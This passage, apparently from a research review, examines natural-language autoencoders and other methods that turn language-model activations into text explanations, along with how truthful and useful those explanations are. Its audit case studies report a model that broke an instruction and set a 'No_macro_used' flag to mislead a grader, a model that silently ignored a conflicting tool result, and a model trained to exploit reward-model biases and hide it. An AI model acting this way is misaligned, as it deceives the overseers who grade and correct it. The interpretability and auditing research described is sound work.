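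As in the maze result, the program rejected every trace written by the model in the last row, yet that model was as accurate as the one trained on correct traces. But the researchers had scrambled only the opening sentences, which still contained the right names and numbers, and had left the rest intact. Because the program checks the whole trace, it rejects a trace with an unreadable opening just as it rejects a page of nonsense. The result therefore shows that part of a trace can be unreadable without hurting the answer, which is a weaker finding than learning from false steps.

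The model trained only on correct traces also produced false steps. Among its right answers, 0.5% had an invalid trace at 15 operations and 31.6% did at 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no formatting or arithmetic errors. Most of these used the wrong quantity from the problem, so a reader who checked only the calculations would have missed the mistake.

Training examples with wrong answers can be useful for a different reason. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models can learn more from model-written solutions with wrong final answers than from human-written solutions. Model-written text is closer to what the learning model would write, and a solution with a wrong answer may contain only a few flawed steps.

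Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested what happens when a model is first trained on false solutions, as a warm start, and then rewarded for right answers. They used a 1-billion-parameter model and grade-school math problems. For the warm start, they prepared one correct set of solutions and 360 corrupted versions, each with errors in 10% to 100% of its solutions. The errors included wrong operators, invented numbers and, in some versions, wrong answers after correct steps.

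A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. After the warm start alone, the model solved 43.6% of the problems if all the example solutions were correct, and an average of 13.8% if all were corrupted. After reinforcement learning, every version solved about 60%, and the worst was less than 2 percentage points behind the version that had started with correct solutions.

Eight very short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, worked better still. A model warm-started on these later solved 69.3% of the problems, compared with 35.0% for a model with no warm start. Misra and colleagues conclude that the warm start mainly teaches the format of a solution, and that the model learns to reason during reinforcement learning.

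As in Zhang and Turner's work, a false warm start did little lasting damage to the score. But reinforcement learning may remove more false claims from calculations than from an NLA's explanations, because a reward for the right answer indirectly discourages many false steps, whereas an NLA loses almost no reward for naming the wrong king. Misra and colleagues scored only the answers, so their results don't show how many of the steps became true. A program like the one that checked the artificial math problems could measure the share of true steps before and after reinforcement learning.

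## What readers can learn from partly false explanations

Anthropic's researchers have used NLA explanations to track down odd behaviour in Claude, although most of the names and details in those explanations are false. They look for themes that recur in the explanations at many tokens, use them to form a hypothesis about the model, and test it by other means.

### Leads from Anthropic's audits

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian sometimes answered in Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took one transcript for each of the five languages and counted how often the explanations named each language. The explanations persistently named the language of the reply, starting well before the model wrote anything in that language, and almost never named other foreign languages. A verbalizer that invented foreign languages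 at random would not produce that pattern.

In the Russian transcript, the user had mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations led the researchers to guess that the training data contained the half-translated examples described earlier, and they then found them. Retraining the model without these examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the replies.

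Another lead came from a test in which a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code. The testers had rigged the code tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 while processing the question and later retrieved that answer.

The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature inside a model contributes to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, before it called the tool. Both the stored result and the tool's result contributed to the final answer, but the stored one contributed more. The explanations also mentioned deception, though only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered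 the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph supports their account of the stored answer but doesn't settle whether they are right about deception.

### Changing behaviour by editing an explanation

The explanation of the couplet about the carrot contained invented lines, but it also mentioned the rabbit with which the model was going to end the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout, then ran both versions through the reconstructor (AR). The difference between the two reconstructions is a direction in activation space:

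Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They added this direction to the model's activation *h* at the line break,

*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. From a strength of 0.5 upwards, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines came out garbled, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

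The invented line about a white jacket did not prevent this. It was in both versions of the explanation, so most of its effect on the reconstruction should have canceled out in the subtraction. An explanation can therefore be useful for steering even if much of it is false, as long as the edited part corresponds to something in the activation.

The edit might have made the word "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned. The experiment on rewards described earlier is less open to this objection. It followed an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had used a macro despite instructions not to and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model had written nothing about misleading one.

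The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers and a user message that asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Steering from "reward" to "penalty" raised the share of odd numbers more than steering with a random vector did, even though the edit didn't change any word for odd or even. However, the original behaviour was fragile and apparently doesn't occur through Anthropic's public interface.

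### A model with a planted objective

In an auditing game, investigators look for a cause that researchers already know because they trained it into the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models (models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

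An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned this model. The agent won if its report identified the motive behind the odd behaviour, which was to exploit known biases of reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the reply, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases".

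That is at least a fourfold improvement, but about six audits in seven still failed. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases. Agents that could search only the first-stage training documents gained nothing from the NLA, since they often found the Oxford study almost at once. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

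### True accounts and close false ones

An auditor can use a partly wrong lead because they will check it next, but an overseer who relies on the explanation itself must be able to tell a true account of the model from a similar false one. Denamganaï tested this with the released NLAs, using 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B.

For each conversation, a Qwen model wrote separate short accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one claim, and up to eight more by changing two. For example, one conversation involved a "reality-shifting" adventure, which a false version changed to a "time-traveling" one. A reader received the explanation and had to pick the true account from a list that also contained one of the two sets of false versions. All the readers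 were models, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. A reader may beat 0.5 without any evidence, because the rivals are all edits of the true account and may have oddities in common. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation and reported

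gain = (score − score with wrong evidence) / (1 − score with wrong evidence)

A gain of 0% means that the right evidence didn't help, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

In an easier version of the test, the false accounts were true descriptions of other conversations. Readers of Qwen's explanations or activations had gains of 58% to 74%, except for a small model that checks whether one text implies another. The results were very different when the false accounts were close rivals to the true one.

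| Reader and evidence (Qwen2.5-7B) | Score | Score with wrong evidence | Gain | Gain when the true account is paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge, transcript | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Model judge, explanation | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| NLA's own reconstructor, explanation | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

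The judge gained about 25% from Gemma's explanations, roughly twice what it gained from Qwen's. But both NLAs' explanations helped far less than the transcript would have. This comparison slightly favours the transcript, because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another model had rejected after reading the transcript.

The reconstructor seemed to do better than the judge, but its gain almost disappeared when Denamganaï paraphrased the true account. This suggests that the reconstructor had been matching wording, while the judge's small gain reflected content. The linear probe also performed poorly, so at least some of the details may be hard to recover from the activation itself.

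Other ways of turning activations into text did not solve the problem. On Gemma, Denamganaï tried an Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The judge gained 19% with the oracle's description in place of the NLA's explanation, and at most 7% with the logit lens, which lists the words that an activation would favour as the next output. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", so it might do better with a question about the accounts themselves.

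### Why explanations can still separate similar texts

Lek and colleagues found that explanations get better during training at distinguishing closely matched texts. They formed 658 pairs of texts with similar wording and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for instance, give opposite answers to "Who lent the book?" A judge answered from an explanation of the right text, then from an explanation of the other one. The separation is

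ln [ p(correct answer | matching explanation) / p(correct answer | other explanation) ]

An explanation that mentioned only the loan of a book would score 0. Across three models, the average separation rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within the first few hundred training steps.

Most of the increase in separation came from the wrong explanation misleading the judge more. Without an explanation, the judge gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Lek and colleagues split the separation into the benefit from the matching explanation and the harm from the wrong one. The benefit rose from 0.19–0.29 to 0.31–0.49, and the harm from 0.44–0.83 to 0.91–1.86.

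The two parts nevertheless measure much the same thing. Both texts in a pair have the same question and two options, so an explanation that gives probability *p* to its own text's answer gives 1 − *p* to the other text's answer. The benefit can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), because *p* can at most double from 0.5 to 1. The harm has no upper limit, because 1 − *p* can get arbitrarily close to zero. A confident and correct explanation therefore contributes much more to the harm than to the benefit.

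Suppose explanations let the judge answer half the questions with 95% confidence and leave it at 50% on the others. The average benefit would be 0.32 and the average harm 1.15, both within the ranges that Lek and colleagues observed. The separation would be about 1.5, even though half the explanations contained nothing useful for the question. So the separation can be large even when a reader often can't tell two texts apart.

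Differences between the tasks probably explain much of what remains. In the test by Lek and colleagues, the judge gets a question that points to the relevant difference, and some questions are about grammar or opinion. In Denamganaï's test, the judge must find a small change in an account of a whole conversation. Lek and colleagues also drew their texts from classification tasks, where a source may be a single sentence. One activation may well preserve who lent the book in a five-word sentence but lose a detail from early in a long conversation.

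Lek and colleagues showed that explanations improve during training from a low starting point, while Denamganaï measured how far two trained NLAs fall short of the transcript. Giving a judge Denamganaï's rivals for the short texts would show how much of the gap comes from the length of the source.

### Hints whose effect is known

Readers can solve all of these lineups from the transcript, without an NLA. An NLA would be more valuable for questions the transcript leaves open, such as why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers can test this by planting a hint and rerunning the model without it, as described earlier.

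*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) for this design. In a follow-up, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. The chains of thought rarely mentioned the hints that the models used.

Denamganaï used the hints from that follow-up to test explanations of activations, this time without a chain of thought. In one prompt, a Stanford professor indicated that a certain option was correct. Others placed the answer in a block of metadata, in a hidden grading function, or in information the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access. Each hint made Qwen2.5-7B choose the hinted option 15 to 35 percentage points more often.

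Denamganaï compared pairs of prompts to separate hints that changed the model's answer from hints that made no difference. In one example, the model answers B without a hint and D when a professor recommends D, so the hint changed its answer. In the matching prompt, the professor recommends B and the model answers B, as it would have done anyway. The answer matches the hint in both transcripts, so readers can't tell the two cases apart without the run that had no hint, which they don't see.

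A reader who knows the subject can score well on this test without any information about the model. The hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the others usually pointed to a right one. The rule "the hint mattered if the hinted option is wrong" therefore achieves a gain of 57%. To make this rule useless, Denamganaï also scored the readers on sets where every hint pointed to a wrong option.

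No reader of the explanations or activations gained more than 8% on any of these sets for either model. None of the explanations mentioned a hint. Readers couldn't even use the explanations to tell which kind of hint the prompt contained, with gains of at most 2% for Qwen and 5% for Gemma.

Yet a linear probe trained on the same activations could partly predict whether the hint had changed the answer. On general-knowledge questions, it ranked a random case where the hint changed the answer above one where it didn't 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma. On questions about hazardous knowledge, the figures were 72% and 76%. The activations therefore contained information that the explanations did not convey in a form these readers could use.

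Denamganaï took the activation just before the model wrote its answer, where the probe worked best. An explanation of the activation at another token might mention the hint. Readers trained on labelled cases might also learn more from explanations. Sood's classifier, which was trained this way, could predict from an explanation's words whether a user's opinion had changed the answer, but a person reading an explanation has no such training.

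### When an explanation gives the answer away

As noted earlier, an explanation can score well on simulatability simply by naming the label. Researchers call this label leakage.

Hase and colleagues proposed a correction in 2020 for explanations that leak the label, meaning that a reader can guess the label from the explanation alone. They first test each explanation for leakage. They then calculate how much the explanations help a reader who also has the input to guess the label, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results with equal weight.

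| Group | Share of explanations | Accuracy with the input alone | Accuracy with input and explanation | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the label away | 80% | 60% | 100% | 40 points |
| Does not | 20% | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

The simple average improvement across all explanations is 31.6 points, mostly because so many of them leak the label. The corrected score is 19 points, which may still be too high because all of it comes from the leaking group. The separate figures for the leaking and non-leaking groups are more informative than the average because they show that explanations in this example help only when they reveal the label.

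An explanation can leak the label without being faulty, because a good reason for calling a review positive will often make the label obvious. But if explanations are scored by how easily the label can be guessed from them, a good reason and a restatement of the label can get the same score.

### Whether a verbalizer adds anything to the input

Explanations of activations can have a similar problem, but they reveal the input text instead of the label. When a test question is about something in the text, a verbalizer can pass by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether earlier methods did more than this. They use "privileged information" to mean information that one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

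Researchers examined two methods that came before NLAs. Patchscopes requires no extra training and inserts an activation into a language model while the model processes a question. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations. The benchmark questions were about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. As a baseline, the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations.

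| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

The baseline did at least as well on average as either method, so doing well on this benchmark doesn't show that a verbalizer has read anything beyond the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own tests of how informative NLA explanations are. They write that a language model given the full input would likely score highly on all the tests, which they use mainly to compare NLAs with each other.

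Li and colleagues then tested whether a verbalizer's answers came from the target model's knowledge or the verbalizer's own. They trained target models on biographies of fictional people and asked verbalizers that hadn't been trained on the biographies about each person's country, favourite food and so on. When names and attributes followed familiar patterns, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time for a Llama model. When the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names were no longer a clue, its accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and attributes, both LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every question.

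In the reverse test, only the verbalizer was trained on facts about the invented people. The target model had no information about them, so a faithful verbalizer should have had nothing to report. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time and the "right" country 12% of the time. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing could explain the result for countries but not for food. The verbalizer was evidently drawing answers from its own training.

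The zero scores are harder to interpret. In a related experiment with invented people, a linear probe on the target's activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time. Those activations may have contained little about the people's attributes, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have failed.

An NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so the two have the same background knowledge, and it is difficult to tell which of them a claim comes from. In the auditing game, for example, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model that had learned about the Oxford study, so it could have remembered the study even though the NLA's own training data didn't mention it. An auditor who wants to discover the hidden objective can use a claim from either source, but someone who wants to know what the model represented at a particular token needs to know which one the claim came from.

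### Predicting behaviour under changed inputs

A reader who understands why a model did something should be able to predict what it would do with a different input. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, so people expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation has misled them. The paper found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models often led to wrong predictions, and that explanations that sounded more plausible did not lead to more accurate ones.

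This test makes leakage less useful, because knowing the original answer isn't enough to answer a changed question. Karvonen and colleagues used the test to evaluate NLAs on naturally occurring behaviour. They collected unexpected responses to real user prompts, had Claude Opus investigate each one by editing the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour occurred before and after each edit.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's results in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names suggested a range, and Gemma seems to have relied on them instead of working through the arithmetic.

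Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into yes-or-no claims that an edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had either the transcript alone or also one of three tools (an NLA, an Activation Oracle, or a sparse autoencoder with feature labels), which it could consult up to five times.

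None of the tools improved Opus's predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help. Three of the researchers, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks, had worked on the original NLA paper, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the results.

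The tools' output sometimes helped Opus by revealing a memorized association. At other times it left out the relevant information or misled Opus, and the gains and losses across predictions cancelled out. The output nearly always described both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. An explanation can correctly mention both parameter names and a wrong range without indicating that one led to the other.

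How much an explanation improves predictions also depends on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to other models. Weak readers predicted better with the explanations, but strong readers predicted worse because the explanations made confident, specific claims about changed inputs, and these claims were often wrong. False claims did less damage to weak readers' predictions because their own guesses were poorer.

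These findings are consistent with the success in the auditing game. A planted objective tends to stand out because the explanations mention something that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as biases of reward models in a conversation about recipes. Denamganaï's theoretical explanation for this advantage is that activations also carry information about what a model has learned in training, which the transcript may not show. In the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied, the cause was usually already in the prompt. The reader had to work out which part mattered, and a list of themes gives little help with that.

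The test leaves out an important use of NLAs, suggesting hypotheses, which is what Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend them for. Karvonen and colleagues measured only whether NLAs help a reader judge hypotheses that someone else has proposed. To address this gap, they re-examined four of the published case studies, including the Russian replies and the ignored tool result. They described each behaviour to Opus without its cause, and in every case Opus could guess the cause that the NLA had suggested.

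This weakens the case studies as evidence that researchers needed an NLA to think of these causes. The NLA may still have helped, since a researcher with several plausible guesses must decide which one to investigate first. For example, persistent mentions of Russian before the word "vodka" are a reason to search the training data for mismatched languages before trying anything else. To measure that benefit, one could give two groups of investigators the same unexplained behaviours, provide only one group with an NLA, and compare how many experiments each needs to find the cause.

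## Changing the reward for explanations of activations

The basic NLA reward compares two vectors without using the source text. Researchers have tried to make explanations truer by checking them against the text, giving the reconstructor a different task, rewarding claims that affect the reconstruction, and retraining the target model. To judge each attempt, we need to know what information the training signal uses and whether a false claim can still increase the reward.

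### Rewarding names and numbers that appear in the text

The LessWrong author who changed "Bing Maps" to "Stripe Payment" had found that mostly false names carried much of the reconstruction. The author concluded that training should correct the names, not remove them, and added a bonus to the reward of the same NLA, for Qwen3.6-27B:

*g* = (names and numbers in the explanation that occur in the source) / (all names and numbers in the explanation)

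If an explanation mentions Jake and 17, and only Jake occurs in the source, *g* is 0.5. The results on new texts were:

| Further training steps | Names and numbers found in the source | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.413 |
| 400 | 26.8% | 0.417 |
| 800 | 41.7% | 0.419 |

Ten language-model judges preferred the new explanations 84% of the time. The same judges had shown almost no preference between explanations from before and after ordinary joint training. The true names evidently worked about as well for reconstruction as the false ones. But FVE normally rises with more training, and the author describes no run that continued for 800 steps without the bonus, so the extra training may have hidden a small reduction in FVE caused by the bonus. The result also comes from only one model.

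A false claim can still earn the bonus if it contains a name from the passage. For example, if a passage mentions King Jungjong, the claim that he wrote the passage scores as high as a true claim about him. Exact string matching also gives no credit for writing "twelve" where the source has "12".

The surest way to match the source is to copy it, which also helps reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, instead of an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also trained a verbalizer that received activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its explanations repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary NLA. Neither had a bonus for matching the source. Copied phrases are true, but someone who already has the transcript learns nothing from them.

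The bonus can also discourage useful claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out. When Claude answered English messages in Russian, the most useful word in the explanations was "Russian", which a user writing in English may not have used. If the word isn't in the source, it affects the bonus in the same way as the name of an invented king. And if a prompt contains a hint from a Stanford professor, mentioning Stanford raises *g*, but correctly stating whether the hint changed the answer does not.

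An explanation can also raise *g* by giving only one safe name. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, closed this loophole by scoring omissions too. Their method is not an NLA. It trains a model to rewrite the source text from an activation, then trains it further on pairs of its own attempts, a better one and a worse one. Part of the score is

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

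where *P* is the share of names and numbers in the rewritten text that occur in the source, and *R* is the share of those in the source that the rewritten text includes. Giving one correct name out of ten makes *P* equal to 1 but *R* only 0.1, for an F1 of 0.18.

When F1 for names was the only reward, one round of training raised it only slightly, from 0.232 to 0.242. Rewarding answers about the text's general meaning improved those answers much more, from 0.254 to 0.363, but slightly lowered F1 for names, to 0.201.

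On summaries of patients' notes, the full method invented a name 10% of the time, compared with 87% to 99% for earlier methods that answer questions directly from an activation. It gave the right name only 3% of the time, so it mostly left names out. The reward didn't cause the low rate of invented names, because the model invented names only 6% of the time before the reward was introduced.

### Having a judge check every claim

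Bazzani and Mossing replaced string matching with a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, that scores the accuracy of an explanation from 1 to 9. The judge compares claims about the text with the text, and predictions with four sampled continuations. A prediction of "rabbit" can therefore raise the score before the word appears. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps, then added the judge's score to the reward for 50 more steps, weighting the score to account for about half of the variation in the reward.

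Changing the reward made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The only clear loss was on a test in which the researchers added a concept to the model's activations and checked whether the explanation mentioned it. The added concept is in the activation but not in the text, so a verbalizer that has learned to avoid claims the text doesn't support may also be less likely to report it.

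When the researchers used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague. For example, one source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the one trained with the judge called it an "academic event or presentation announcement" at a "likely university setting".

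Under the judge's instructions, vague statements earn almost no credit, but wrong details lose many points. If a right name earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, naming a king would raise the verbalizer's expected score only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. With ten equally likely kings, it would do better to leave the name out. This vagueness improves the explanation if the activation doesn't contain the detail, but makes it worse if it does.

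A judge that reads the text still can't check claims about the model's processing. Under Bazzani and Mossing's instructions, claims about the model's inner state neither raise nor lower the reward, even when they are false.

### Information that leaves the average unchanged

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor's task because ordinary reconstruction cannot reward some of the information an explanation contains. They did not use the source text in the reward.

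For a given text, let μ be the average of all the activations for which the verbalizer writes that text. All activations have length one, and so does the reconstruction *u*. The average error is therefore

average of ‖*h* − *u*‖² = 2 − 2(μ · *u*)

The product μ · *u* is largest when *u* points in the same direction as μ, and it then equals the length of μ. The lowest possible error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

For example, if a text could describe either of two equally likely activations 60° apart, their average has length 0.87 and the lowest possible error is 0.27. Extra information in the text can lower this limit only by making the average longer.

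Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely activations that point east, west, north and south. The table adds two more texts for comparison.

| Text | Remaining directions | Length of average | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | All four | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | East, west | 0 | 2 |
| "North or east" | North, east | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "East" | East | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "north or east" each rule out half of the directions, but "horizontal" earns no reward because east and west cancel out. Real activations will rarely cancel so exactly. The example proves that some information can go unrewarded, but it doesn't show that much information goes unrewarded in practice.

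### Rewarding explanations that help remove noise

In the new method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, and learns to recover the original. The noisy copy is

*x* = *ah* + *b*ε, with *a*² + *b*² = 1

where ε is random noise and *a* and *b* set how much of the original remains. Suppose the true direction is east, at (1, 0), and the noisy copy, after rescaling, lands at (0.55, 0.5). This is almost as close to north as to east. At the noise level in the researchers' example, the probability is about 51% for east and 44% for north. The best estimate is a compromise between the two, with a squared error of 0.44. The word "horizontal" rules out north, so the probability of east rises above 95% and the error falls to about 0.01. The explanation now earns a reward even though it leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged.

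The explanation adds nothing when there is hardly any noise, because the copy already shows the activation. If there is only noise, the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again. The reward therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. In the example with four directions, "horizontal" raises the total by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the information gained by ruling out half the possibilities.

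Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA for three models. Each cell below gives the result for the ordinary NLA, then for Flow-NLA.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing defects per explanation | Classification questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 1.63 → 0.99 | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 1.38 → 0.89 | 84.2% → 83.8% |
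| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 1.50 → 0.75 | 77.5% → 78.4% |

The explanations are about as useful for classification as before and contain fewer errors, but most of their claims are still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly prevents the damage that ordinary training does, and the share of unsupported claims stayed near or below where it was right after the warm start.

A false claim can still raise the new reward. If the verbalizer wrote "vertical" whenever the activation pointed east or west, a reconstructor that had learned this mapping would remove the noise just as well. The relabelling proof therefore applies to Flow-NLA too. The new task also doesn't discourage guessing, since naming one of ten equally likely kings at random still gets the same reward as writing "a Joseon king". Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may still favour unsupported wording.

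It is therefore unclear why the claims became more accurate. Fewer garbled sentences or a shift towards claims about themes may explain part of the change, and the published percentages don't separate themes from details. Lek and colleagues also warn that the runs differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward.

Denamganaï points out that the ordinary reward compares a reconstruction with only one target, not with a set of alternatives. Flow-NLA instead rewards an explanation for ruling out other activations. But an explanation can rule out many activations without ruling out the false account that an overseer needs to reject.

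### Rewarding claims that affect the reconstruction

Dingeto's flip test checks whether the reconstruction depends on a specific claim in an explanation. Only about 2% of such claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA had passed. Dingeto tried to raise that share by rewarding clauses that affected the reconstruction. One version used rejection sampling, which generates several explanations and trains the verbalizer on the best ones. The other used reinforcement learning. Both raised the training score, but flip test results did not clearly improve.

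| Drop in score needed to count | Original NLA | After rejection sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

All the differences are within the margin of error. The verbalizer raised its reward by merging and rearranging sentences. Suppose an explanation has two clauses, "the text mentions Redmond" and "it mentions Bing Maps", and changing either lowers the score by 0.03. With a threshold of 0.05, neither clause counts. If the verbalizer joins them into one clause, changing that clause lowers the score by 0.06, so it counts. The share of clauses that count rises from none to all, although the explanation makes the same claims.

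Even if the verbalizer couldn't raise the reward in this way, it would still be rewarded for the wrong thing. In the story about Mia, the reconstruction depended on three false words but not on her correct name, so rewarding dependence would have encouraged the verbalizer to use false words as a private code. No reward can recover the many details that seemed to be missing from the Qwen activations.

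Choosing explanations for their truth did not help much either. Dingeto generated five explanations for each activation and had a judge pick the most truthful. This lowered the share of false claims only from 74.7% to 68.8%, because few of the explanations the verbalizer was likely to write were mostly true. Reinforcement learning can go further, since each update changes what the verbalizer is likely to write next, but it also has to start from the explanations the verbalizer already produces.

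### Training the model being explained

Dingeto also changed the target model. Training it to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions removed facts that a probe could previously read. The NLA can't reconstruct everything in an activation, and removing what it misses brings the activation and its reconstruction closer together. The model predicted text as well as before, so its ordinary performance didn't show that these facts were gone.

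RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors, uses facts from outside the model as its targets. The researcher chooses some facts in advance and trains simple linear predictors to read them from the activation while the model itself trains. The quantity to minimize is

language-modelling loss + *w* × error in predicting the chosen facts

where *w* sets how much the second part counts. The explanation doesn't enter this signal, so no false claim can raise or lower it. The researcher then trains an ordinary NLA on the new model's activations.

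This worked almost perfectly on the template stories and the marketplace scenes. In all five runs, newly fitted probes could read every chosen fact, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. The NLAs stated those facts correctly almost every time and developed no private codes.

In a check of 400 stories, 733 of the ordinary model's 1,200 claims about names, places and objects were false, while none of the RECAP model's were. But RECAP did not teach the verbalizer to leave out claims about activities and endings, which the activation couldn't contain. The RECAP model made 800 such claims, and 706 were false.

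### What RECAP achieves on ordinary text

Dingeto next applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, with further training on ordinary text. The chosen facts included whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the preceding 64 tokens.

| | Ordinary model | RECAP model |
|---|---|---|
| How well a new probe detects the chosen words (AUROC) | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Words stated in explanations that had occurred | 6% | 44% |
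| Words that had occurred and that explanations stated | 7% | 29% |
| Stated words on which the reconstruction relied | 48% | 78% |

The explanations became much more accurate, but more than half of their words were still false. The reconstruction relied on 78% of the words and only 44% were true, so at least a third were false but still helped the reconstruction. RECAP had eliminated the false wording in the template stories, but it did not do so here.

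The activation contained more information than the explanations conveyed. A probe that detected the same share of the words present as the explanations did would have been right about 80% of the time. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap. For the chosen facts, an auditor would do better to use the probe than to read the explanation.

For 64 words, RECAP raised the language-modelling loss by 0.010 nats, though the margin of error includes zero. That is a rise of about 1% in perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or about 15% to 22% in perplexity. This is a large increase for a list of words that covers only a small part of what an auditor might want to know.

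The training target also matters. In one run with 512 words, the predictors reached a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes could not decode the words any better than before. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed this.

When Dingeto continued training the model without the predictors, most of the improvement disappeared within 250 steps. Using them at every tenth step preserved much of it. To keep the improvement, a developer would therefore have to include the predictors in every later stage of training.

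RECAP's main limitation is that it covers only facts chosen in advance. Words outside the list became no easier to read. In Anthropic's auditing game, the investigators didn't know they were looking for an invented Oxford study, so they could not have put it on a list. RECAP also doesn't ensure that the model uses the facts it makes readable. Altering the chosen content in an activation barely changed the model's behaviour, so readers might learn little about why the model acted as it did, even from a true explanation of that content.

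### The four signals compared

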